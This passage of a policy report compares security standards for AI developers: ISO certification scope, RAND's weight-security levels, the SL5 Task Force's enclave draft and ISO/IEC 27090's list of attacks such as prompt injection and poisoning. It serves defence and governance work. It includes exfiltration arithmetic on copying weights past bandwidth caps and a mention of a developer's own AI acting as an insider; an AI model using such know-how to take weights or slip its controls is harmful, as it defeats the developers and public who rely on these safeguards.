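The 2024 edition lets certifiers count people who do identical work as fewer people. European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, determination of initial number of persons* explains that the number counted can be as low as the square root of the actual number, depending on the risk of the work. In its example, a company with 144 staff has 49 technicians, who count as seven. That step alone would reduce the total to 102 and, by the 2015 table, shorten the audit from 13 days to 12.

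The method makes sense for technicians who all follow one procedure, because an auditor learns little more from interviewing all of them than from interviewing a few. It works less well for AI agents, which are left out of the count because the tables refer to persons. If the wholesaler replaced half its clerks with agents, the standard calculation would shorten its audit, even though the agents would give attackers another way to reach its data.

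### How many certificates there are

ISO publishes an annual survey of certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the results, lists 96,709 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates covering 179,877 sites, almost two per certificate. It has no row for ISO/IEC 42001, which was a year old when the survey period ended. The next edition counts accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026).

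The count covers certificates and sites, but does not show how much of each organisation is certified. A bank that certifies one data centre adds as much to the total as a bank that certifies its entire business.

### Certificates held by AI developers

IBM, which develops the Granite family of AI models, has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with an unusually wide scope. Bureau Veritas, the certifier, describes a corporate management system that supports the worldwide development and operation of IBM's "software, infrastructure, consulting, support, research, and internal corporate IT functions". IBM first obtained the certificate in November 2015 and had a recertification audit in November 2024. The certificate's site is "virtual", at IBM's headquarters address.

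On a plain reading, this scope includes the systems that store model weights, since they belong to development, research or infrastructure. It would also include IBM's own training clusters and, under corporate IT, the AI agents that its staff use internally. But the certificate mentions none of these, so a customer cannot tell whether the auditors examined them or other parts of a very large company. A customer could ask for the Statement of Applicability that the certificate cites, dated 27 May 2026.

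There is less published evidence for ISO/IEC 42001. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an unsigned online reference, dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and lists IBM Granite, the software company UiPath and Changi Airport among later holders. It also calls Anthropic's certificate the first, a claim that needs better support than an unsigned page. If the date is right, the certifier did its audit before ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 42006.

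ISO/IEC 42001 leaves access control to ISO/IEC 27001, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence that a developer protects its model weights, whatever the certificate's scope. An auditor could examine every AI system the developer has without testing who can copy the weights. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is more relevant, but only if its scope includes the places where the weights are.

A hypothetical developer has a certificate that covers "the development and operation of the company's API and chat assistant". The weights on the machines that answer customers are in scope. During training, the developer saves many earlier versions of each model on a research cluster, and it may keep its newest model there for months before customers see it. If the developer treats research as a separate activity, the certificate covers neither these copies nor the agents its researchers use on the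 cluster. ISO's shared definition of "organization" allows this.

A customer who rents the chat assistant may not care about the research cluster, since none of the customer's data goes there. A government worried about weight theft would care more about the cluster than the assistant. Both might receive the same certificate in answer to their questions.

### Evidence on what certification achieves

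Certification might bring a company more business without making it any safer, so evidence of one benefit is weak evidence of the other. *The impact of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on digital trade*, by Wu, Liu and Niu, examines the relationship between security certification and digital trade. The three were master's students at China Jiliang University, and ISO gave them a research grant and collaborated on the report. Foreign customers can rarely inspect a supplier's security, so a certificate could increase trade simply by reassuring them. Trade could also lead to certification, because companies that already sell abroad face more customers who demand certificates.

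The effect of certification on breaches is hard to measure. Companies that seek certification often hold sensitive data and may attract more attacks, or they may have taken security seriously long before they were audited. Companies with good monitoring also discover breaches that others would miss, so certified companies could report more incidents because they are better run. And a breach may occur in a part of the company that the certificate doesn't cover.

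Serious breaches are also rare, so measuring whether certification reduces them requires a large sample. Suppose that 2% of uncertified firms suffer one in a year and that certification halves the rate. A study would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With nearly 97,000 certificates in the 2024 survey, researchers could find enough firms. They could not run a similar study on the theft of frontier weights, because RAND knew of hardly any cases. Any claim that certification protects weights must therefore rest on an argument about the controls and how auditors check them.

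Some companies may also get certified by writing policies that staff ignore and completing the records shortly before each audit. Auditors have limited time to detect this. In 12 eight-hour days, a team has 96 hours, or about an hour for each of the 93 controls in Annex A, and it must also check the management clauses, hold meetings and write a report. Auditors therefore examine samples. They can ask an administrator to show the current settings instead of reading the policy on settings, and the annex to ISO/IEC 27006-1 indicates where such tests are possible. Annual surveillance audits also make the pretence harder to maintain, though the company knows roughly when the auditors will come.

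### A working process or resistance to an attacker

Defenders of certification reply to critics that a certificate is meant to show that a company has a working process for treating risks, not that it can resist a particular attacker. On this view, a breach at a certified company does not by itself show that the audit failed.

A process that exists only in documents is not enough for certification. Nigel Croft and Dick Hortensius, who served as chair and secretary of ISO's coordinating group for management standards, discuss the 2021 revision of the shared text in *A harmonised approach to management system standards* (2021). They explain that every management standard must state the results its system is meant to achieve, and that auditors use these as a reference point when judging whether the system is effective. They call this principle "Output Matters". A company with complete paperwork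 and frequent breaches from the same cause should therefore have trouble keeping its certificate, because Clause 10 requires it to find and remove the cause.

There is also a practical argument for certifying the process. A test of a system's resistance to attack shows how it performed on one day against the methods the testers knew, but attackers' methods change. An organisation that reassesses its risks, corrects its mistakes and answers to an auditor each year has a better chance of keeping up with them.

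An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't show which attackers a developer can stop. If a developer judges that it cannot afford to stop a foreign intelligence service, it can accept that risk, and auditors can still find that its process works as planned. The certificates have no equivalent of RAND's security levels, so a developer able to stop only ordinary criminals could hold the same certificate as one able to stop a well-funded state.

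## Frontier weight protection as a module

ISO/IEC 27001 does not describe the attacker an organisation's defences should stop, so a standard for frontier model weights would have to take that description from another source. RAND provided one in its 2024 study of weight theft, and later proposals have built on it.

### Attackers graded by capacity

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), the size of the operation they can mount. Its five categories are thresholds on a continuous scale. For each category, RAND describes a security level (SL), a set of measures that should stop an attacker of that capacity.

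| Attacker | Roughly comparable operation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: leading state services, routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
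| OC5: the most capable state services, top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. A state service willing to spend $100 million on one theft would fall between OC4 and OC5, and a developer at SL4 could not count on stopping it.

RAND also compiled 38 attack vectors, the routes by which a thief could reach the weights, in nine categories that range from simple social engineering to a military takeover. It included vectors for which it found evidence of successful use against a real digital system, some that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, and a few that several experts said had been used without any public record.

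The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, for a total of 190 estimates. For example, RAND (2024) gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning software, and the most capable states more than 80%. The scores are rounded averages of the opinions RAND received, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They are a reasonable way to rank threats, but they don't measure how likely a developer at SL4 is to withstand an attack.

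The measures range from off-the-shelf products at SL1 to strict network isolation at SL5, where RAND included some that were not yet feasible. A more general RAND guide to AI security includes a control to encrypt the weights and let only authorised staff reach them. The grading matters because a developer could do that well enough to stop an amateur and still lose the weights to a state intelligence service.

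RAND offered the levels as guidelines and said they should not be treated as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, is closer to a standard for one level. It proposes 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors and estimates that a developer could introduce them gradually within six to 12 months. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

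Little public evidence shows which level developers have reached. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, even a routine operation by a leading state service would probably succeed against either company.

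### The same scale for algorithmic insights

A rival state could also steal the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It estimates the value of this know-how from language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. Better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, equivalent to almost tripling the available computing each year.

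Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an engineer can give away a training method in conversation. The study lists 44 attack vectors, and its participants rated those that exploit people and careless procedures as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, which limits how many people and machines hold a complete insight.

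Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels and match them to the same five attacker categories. A developer can choose different levels for weights and insights. In their example, a developer pursues level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights because it thinks spies are more interested in the weights. The insight levels depend on the weight levels because a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. A developer must therefore reach a suitable weight level before adding the measures for insights.

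The two RAND frameworks are modules in the same sense as ISO's cloud and privacy standards, but they share an attacker scale instead of management clauses. Each adds its own asset, attack vectors and measures. The shared scale lets a developer compare protections that otherwise have little in common, such as rules on conference talks and encryption of model files. ISO's shared clauses cover how to run audits and correct mistakes, which the scale does not. The scale and the clauses do not conflict, so a family of AI security standards could use both.

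### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the group's standard, released as version 0.1 in March 2026. It acknowledges OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but this does not mean they endorse the text.

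The Task Force does not ask developers to adopt SL5 now, but wants them to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, security features in chips and vetted staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* argues that the work is urgent because current best practice does not reach SL5 and, on the present course, AI will probably automate much of AI research before developers get there. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a lead researcher on RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme in the United States with a similar aim.

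The draft assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level. Its main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose best models are valuable mostly for internal use. In 2024, RAND assumed that frontier weights must stay online to serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues drop this assumption for the models they cover, which allows much stricter isolation, but a developer could not sell a model to the public from a network built to their draft.

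The draft protects more than the weights. The assets are:

- "covered models", which the developer itself designates as needing SL5
- research and software that could help a rival build comparable models
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a backdoor
- outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation

The draft covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, so it also addresses sabotage. Its screening of inputs for planted attacks brings it close to application security. It sets one security level for both weights and research know-how, whereas RAND's two frameworks would let a developer choose a different level for each.

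### Weight enclaves

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines. Only these machines have direct access to covered models, and training, fine-tuning and running the models all take place on them.

The enclave that holds the weights accepts a new program only after the program has passed testing and the developer has cryptographically signed it. Researchers cannot log in and type in a program themselves. The model's answers leave through a link with a fixed maximum speed. If the model proposes an experiment, other machines run it in a confined environment outside the enclave.

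Each enclave must be in a single building or site. Enclaves must not have direct network connections to each other, so staff carry large files between them on encrypted disks. These rules could prevent developers from training one model across several sites, which they might want to do because few sites have enough electricity. The draft mentions a speculative alternative in which staff carry each day's training results between sites by hand.

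The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, including shielding against radio emissions. The developer sorts its staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter without an escort, and they must always enter in groups of at least two.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect planted attacks in training data, and whether long-distance links can resist attack by a state even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series.

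### Overlays

SP 800-53 is the usual catalogue of controls for US government systems. Federal agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, which calls for controls from the catalogue, according to the *SAFEAI Full Report* by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. The division is broadly like ISO's, with the process in one document and the controls in another.

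An overlay adapts an existing control catalogue to one use by selecting, changing and adding controls. SP 800-53 suits this method because many of its controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Control PE-3(8), for instance, requires access control vestibules (small lobbies with two interlocking doors) at locations the organisation defines, and the SL5 draft specifies every entry and exit point of the protected zones. ISO/IEC 27002 has no such blanks, so an ISO add-on can give advice on a control but has no ready place to set a value.

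Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for choosing an overlay. High-security organisations already use SP 800-53 and have tested it in practice. Organisations that follow SP 800-53 can adopt an overlay easily. An overlay shows only the difference from the existing rules, so readers can see what SL5 adds.

The web edition of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June 2026, lists 43 controls in ten families. RAND's SL3 has 262, but the SL5 list covers only measures with long lead times. The Task Force expects a full version to include most controls from existing high-security baselines, and intends to start from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's level for cloud services that handle secret information.

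The method has limits even within the draft. The rules on building construction have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53, so they are in a separate section outside the overlay. Ten of the 43 controls mostly refer the developer to another NIST publication on supply chains.

Overlays can also stack. The unfinished *SL5 Control Catalog* has a baseline and optional overlays for developers that make further assumptions, such as that their own AI might act as an insider or that construction firms are untrustworthy. Impact Level 6 is a stack of four sets of rules, and where two conflict, the later one prevails. ISO has no such precedence rule for a company that uses two control add-ons.

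### A cap on traffic leaving an enclave

The draft's last defence against weight theft is a fixed, hardware-enforced limit on the speed of the enclave's outgoing link. A thief who has defeated every other measure undetected still has to wait for the file to transfer. The defence works only if the model is much larger than the data that must legitimately leave the enclave. Otherwise, Thiergart and colleagues require other controls.

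The time a thief needs to copy a model's weights is the file size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. A thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model might shorten this by first compressing the weights, for example by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16.

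| Cap on the link | Full copy, 2 TB | Compressed copy, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1,000 Mbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |

These figures assume that the thief uses the link's full capacity. A thief who uses only a tenth of it to hide among normal traffic needs ten times as long. But if three enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 1 Mbit/s link, a thief inside all three could take a third of the file from each and finish in 62 days. A sensible rule would therefore cap the combined link speed of all enclaves that hold the same model.

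At about four bytes per token, a link capped at 1 Mbit/s carries some 31,000 tokens of text a second, or 2.7 billion a day. That is probably enough for many research uses, though a popular public service would need far more. The cap would still let a thief collect a large amount of text for training an imitation of the model. It would also not stop the theft of algorithmic insights, which could be sent over the link in moments.

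The draft tells developers to choose a limit based on the model's size and the threat. It sets no figure and lists the exact threshold among its open questions.

### The cap in three forms

The same requirement would be written differently in a control add-on, a standalone sibling standard and an overlay. The wording below is hypothetical, except for the number and title of the NIST control.

| Form | Possible wording | What an auditor would check |
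|---|---|---|
| Control add-on to ISO/IEC 27002 | "The organization should physically limit the rate at which data can leave an environment holding protected model weights." | Whether the Statement of Applicability includes the control and, if so, whether the limit is in place and deals with the recorded risk |
| Standalone sibling of ISO/IEC 27001 | "The organization shall determine the shortest acceptable time for copying a protected model, limit the outbound rate accordingly, and retain documented information." | Whether management set a time, whether the limit follows from it, and whether the records are complete |
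| Overlay on SP 800-53 | "SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration. Test frequency: every three months. Combined outbound rate for each covered model: no more than 1 Mbit/s." | Whether the hardware holds traffic below 1 Mbit/s in a test, and whether the developer ran its own tests on schedule |

Suppose a developer with a 2-terabyte model sets its limit at 100 Mbit/s because its researchers complained about delays. A thief could copy the model in less than two days.

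Under the add-on, the auditor would find the control in the Statement of Applicability and a working limit on the link. The auditor could ask whether such a high limit treats the risk of theft, and a persistent auditor might report a weakness in the risk treatment. But as with the cloud controls, the add-on itself contains no requirement that the developer would fail to meet.

Under the sibling standard, the developer would have to write down its shortest acceptable time. A limit of one day would meet the requirement if management signed off on it, just as ISO/IEC 42001 lets a developer set its own pass mark for tests. If the drafters put the requirement in the standard's own Annex A, the developer could also leave it out, with a justification. It could not leave out a requirement in Clause 8.

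The developer fails under the overlay, whatever its management thinks of the risk. The assessor can measure the link's speed by sending test data through it. NIST's companion to the catalogue, SP 800-53A, describes what assessors should examine, whom they should interview and what they should test for each control.

Whether the overlay's speed cap clearly binds developers depends on where its drafters put it. The SL5 draft describes the cap under "supplemental guidance", which a developer could argue is not binding. A fixed speed can also become inadequate over time, because smaller models take less time to copy. At 1 Mbit/s, a thief could copy a 200-gigabyte model in 18.5 days. Setting a minimum copying time instead, such as 180 days for the smallest usable version of the model, would keep the protection the same as models change.

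### Choosing controls by risk or by attacker

Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls to address them. A security level instead fixes the measures according to the attacker they must stop, so a developer at SL5 cannot skip limits on link speed or the vetting of guards by accepting the risk.

A standard could combine the two by requiring the developer to assess its risks, declare a target level for each model, and apply every measure that belongs to that level. The developer would still make a judgement, but only once, about the level, instead of 43 or 262 times about individual controls. Customers and governments could also compare developers, because any two that had declared SL3 would have had to take the same minimum measures.

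The weak point is that developers choose their own security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice to them, and the SL5 draft does the same in effect by letting them decide which models are covered. A company under commercial pressure could declare a low level or cover few models, and an auditor would have little ground for objecting. Someone else, such as a regulator or a customer, would have to set the minimum.

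There is also a case for the ISO method. The levels rest on expert opinion about attacks that have rarely or never happened to AI developers, and a fixed list could make a company spend money on measures that do little in its buildings and systems. A developer that assesses its own risks may notice threats missing from the list. A level should therefore be a minimum, and the developer should still have to assess the risks it does not cover.

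### A standard for very few users

ISO expects a management standard to suit organisations of every kind, but frontier weights concern only a small group. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and includes model weight protection among the elements it analyses. A company can have such a policy without holding a frontier model, so probably fewer than 12 would need SL4 or SL5.

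A new certifiable standard for a dozen companies would have trouble passing ISO's justification study. A sector version of ISO/IEC 27001 would better suit measures that concern one kind of company. An add-on set of controls would be easier still, and could apply to any organisation that holds valuable weights, including cloud companies and research institutes.

An ISO standard could also come too late. If national bodies approved a project at the end of 2026, it would have until the end of 2029 to reach approval. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029, and construction and chip design have to start years earlier.

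ISO's membership may also make agreement harder. China's national body is a participating member of SC 27, the committee most likely to own the standard. It and several others would be voting on measures intended to keep out their own governments' intelligence services. Agreement is still possible, since national bodies have agreed on strong encryption standards in the same committee, but these members' interests make consensus least likely on the highest level. Some of that level's details, such as the exact arrangement of monitoring, may be better left out of a public document.

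### Performance levels for an internal asset

ISO's ban on performance levels in management standards does not cover an organisation's own premises. The link out of an enclave is part of those premises, just as a locked door is, so a committee could write a 1 Mbit/s limit on that link into a management standard.

The answer changes if someone else owns the enclave, as when a developer rents computing from a cloud company that builds enclaves for several clients. The cap is then a feature of the cloud company's service, and a standard that set the cap would be setting a performance level for that service. The drafters could avoid this by requiring the developer and the cloud company to agree on a cap in their contract, much as the cloud standard requires them to agree on other duties.

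The question arises again when developers use the weights to serve the public. At SL3 or SL4, a developer may still answer customers from the machines that hold the weights, so a cap on the outgoing link also limits what customers can receive. The committee could argue that it is limiting theft and that any effect on the service is incidental. Companies and other committees would likely still object to a number that in practice decided how many customers a developer could serve.

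Even where the rules allow numbers, SC 27 has mostly avoided them. None of the 93 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 sets a maximum speed or a minimum password length, because a figure that suited a bank would not suit a school. This would be less of a problem in a standard for a few companies with similar assets and attackers.

### Graded levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, power stations and waterworks. It shows that an international family of standards can be modular and have graded levels. The series has separate parts for plant owners, the companies that maintain the plants, whole control systems, and their components. A valve maker can follow the part on components and ignore the rest.

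Its four security levels are defined by the type of attacker, as RAND's are. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation. Levels 3 and 4 protect against attackers with sophisticated means and specialist skills in control systems. These attackers have moderate resources and motivation at level 3, and extended resources and high motivation at level 4.

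Part 3-3, on systems, has basic requirements and a set of enhancements for higher levels. The requirement on dividing networks is close to the idea of an enclave:

- Level 1: the control network is logically separate from other networks, and critical parts of it are separate from the rest.
- Level 2: the separation is also physical.
- Level 3: the control network can also run without any connection to other networks.
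- Level 4: the most critical networks are also isolated, both logically and physically, from the others.

An owner divides its plant into zones, assesses the risk in each, and sets a target level for each. The series distinguishes this target from the level a product can provide and from the level the owner has achieved. Levels can also differ by type of protection, so a zone may need level 4 for availability and level 2 for confidentiality.

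Zones would help with the developer whose ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covered its chat service but not its research cluster. They would not force the developer to include the cluster in a certificate. But if a standard required it to list every place that holds the weights and declare a level for each, a reader could see that the newest model was in a level 2 zone.

IEC 62443 also relies on a separate management system. The 2024 second edition of Part 2-1, which is for plant owners, omits earlier requirements that duplicated those of an information security management system. An owner can use ISO/IEC 27001 for policy, internal audit and improvement, and Part 2-1 for plant-specific requirements. A weight protection standard could likewise leave general security management to ISO/IEC 27001 and cover only the requirements specific to weights.

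The comparison has limits. A market for certified control-system products could develop because thousands of plants use control systems and many buy the same components, whereas frontier developers are few and build much of their own infrastructure. The top level of IEC 62443 also does not distinguish routine state operations from those with billion-dollar budgets, as RAND's SL4 and SL5 do. Both schemes abbreviate their levels as "SL", so a supplier could truthfully advertise a product as SL 3 under IEC 62443 even if it does not meet RAND's SL3.

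### Who might require a weight standard

Market pressure alone would lead few developers to adopt SL4 or SL5, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear sites, chemical plants and health care, get companies to follow security standards. In each case, an agency or an industry body had concluded that the market would not produce enough security.

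The paper found that successful regimes have four elements: a body with authority and expertise, a set of security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where one is weak, fewer companies comply and security gaps are more common. Regimes also do better when they match the burden to each company's risk and capacity and consult the companies affected.

Of these elements, the SL5 draft provides little beyond requirements. The developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Outside audits would also pose problems, because an auditor without the highest clearance could enter a protected zone only with a constant escort and would learn a good deal about its defences.

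Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to promote security among AI developers and compare them:

| Approach | Who would be in charge | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | A new institute in the US Department of Commerce | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | An extension of FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services | Medium | Medium | Medium |
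| Industry certification | A consortium with third-party auditors | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Each company | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about regimes that do not exist, and all seven precedents are American. The ratings still show which form of standard would suit which authority. A regulator that inspects sites and runs its own penetration tests needs measures that a company can fail, which favours an overlay or something like it. Mitch and colleagues suggest that legally enforced requirements could draw on NIST standards and include protection against attacks by states. FedRAMP already uses SP 800-53, so an overlay would fit federal purchasing with little change, but a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government.

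Industry certification is the closest to the ISO system, with voluntary membership, outside auditors and a public register of certified companies. Its requirements would probably be the weakest of the three regimes, because companies could leave if they found them too strict. That may be enough for SL3, which RAND expects developers to reach within about a year. At SL5, a developer may need government help even to vet its staff, so a certifier could not run the scheme alone.

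## AI application and agent security as a module

Probably fewer than a dozen companies need the highest levels of weight protection, but every organisation that runs an AI product has to guard it against manipulation. On 14 October 2026 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, SC 27's standard on attacks against AI systems, for any organisation that develops or uses them. Other bodies in Europe and the United States had already written requirements, controls and tests for parts of the problem.

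### Advice on attacks

One of SC 27's working groups began the project in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. ChatGPT appeared that year, and the standard took four years to complete. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post from the final draft stage, says that ISO standards usually take three years or more and that a field this changeable is extremely hard to standardise.

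The standard covers at least a dozen threats. Among them are data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion, which ISO/IEC 42001 also names. Others include:

- Evasion: an attacker crafts an input that makes the model give a wrong answer.
- Membership inference: an attacker works out whose records the developer used for training.
- Prompt injection: an attacker's text overrides the instructions of whoever runs the model.
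- Output injection: the model's answer carries an attack into another program that trusts it.

Each threat gets about a page describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. A separate clause explains how mitigations affect other threats and one another. The annexes match attacks to stages of an AI system's life cycle and to the assets at risk, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data.

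All of this is guidance, so auditors cannot certify anyone against it. The standard "aims to provide information to organizations", according to the scope reproduced by the Serbian standards institute (ISS) in *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). The final draft's title included the word "Guidance" but the published title does not, so a buyer could mistake the standard for a set of requirements.

SC 27 organized ISO/IEC 27090 by threat instead of following the order of the controls in ISO/IEC 27002, so it is not a control add-on like the cloud standard either. A firm with an ISO/IEC 27001 system can still use the measures in ISO/IEC 27090 under Clause 6.1.3, but it must turn the advice into controls before listing them in a Statement of Applicability.

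ISO/IEC 27090 covers model theft, but its page of advice is short for the subject. RAND, by comparison, proposed 262 controls for SL3 alone. ISO27001security also criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders, and insiders are one of the more likely routes to a developer's weights. A developer could use the standard to put theft on its list of risks, but would need another source to decide how strong its defences should be.

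ISO/IEC 27090's coverage of agents is less certain. AgenticRail's *Agentic AI Security Gaps in ISO/IEC 27090*, which examines the February 2026 final draft, argues that agents carrying out a series of actions with real effects fall outside the standard's scope. AgenticRail sells a product for that gap, so it has an interest in finding one, but none of the standard's main clauses or annexes is specifically about agents. The standard covers prompt injection, which attackers can use to take control of an agent, but may include much less on limiting what the agent can do afterwards.

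ISO/IEC 27091, a companion on privacy, is not yet published, and ISO lists it as still in the approval phase. SC 27 began it in 2023 and registered the final draft on 13 July 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091* (2026). It too is guidance. The 2025 draft explains how to analyse privacy risks, describes attacks that expose personal data in a model, and suggests measures such as limiting access, anonymising data and filtering inputs and outputs. It refers to ISO/IEC 27090 for wider security matters. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* criticises the draft for not dealing adequately with people who withdraw consent after a developer has trained a model on their data.

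NIST is preparing similar advice based on its Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes that organisations can aim for. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI in defence. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. It was still reviewing comments when it last updated the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported an early criticism that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another.

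The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US government departments to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has renamed its projects but has not changed the documents it had already issued.

### Requirements and controls

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Most of their provisions are requirements, worded with "shall". ETSI first published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British industry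 association techUK, the standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

The standard is voluntary. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation for it. ETSI has a companion guide, TS 104 216, on evaluating conformity. The standard has no normative references, so a firm can conform to it without conforming to ISO/IEC 27001.

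Its provisions cover both process and controls. Developers and operators must create and test an incident plan, give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and log what the system and its users do. The requirements for weights are limited. Where weights could be confidential, developers must put "proportionate protections in place", but they judge for themselves what is proportionate.

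NIST's control overlays for AI will be closer to a checklist, since they adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to particular uses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the security of AI developers. The third would cover the wholesaler's invoice agent, and the fifth is for companies that build models. As of 20 October 2026, the project had published a concept paper, dated August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but nothing for agents. Once the overlays exist, federal agencies that already use SP 800-53 can adopt them through their existing procedures, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*.

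The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped write the new cloud standard, already has a full catalogue of controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives in 18 domains and covers both AI security problems. It contains all of the Alliance's existing cloud controls and adds a domain on model security, whose 13 controls cover topics including prompt injection and the protection of weights.

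The matrix also goes beyond the cloud standard's two columns, with guidance for five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider, AI customer and cloud provider. According to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, each control is the responsibility of one role or is shared.

Bregkou compares the matrix with other frameworks and finds that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves no gap for 145 of the 247 objectives, a partial gap for 97 and a full gap for only five. These figures look generous, because the matrix includes controls on buildings, staff devices and encryption keys, none of which appears among the 38 controls of ISO/IEC 42001. The count probably relies on general management clauses that would lead a careful organisation to such controls. The figures therefore do not show that an AI management certificate covers most of a company's security.

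Companies can show that they follow the matrix through the Alliance's STAR for AI programme. At Level 1, a company answers 320 questions about itself and can have software check the answers. At Level 2, an outside auditor assesses the controls. The Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes the first version, from November 2025, which required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now also lists routes through ISO/IEC 27001 and through SOC 2, an American type of audit report on a service company's controls.

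On the ISO routes, the auditor examines the matrix as part of the ISO audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) adds rules for certifiers to those they already follow in ISO/IEC 27006-1 for security and ISO/IEC 42006 for AI. Auditors also use a maturity model to score how well the company manages each area. STAR for AI therefore works much like a dependent extension, except that the Alliance owns it and can revise it without a ballot of national bodies.

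### Testing an agent every quarter

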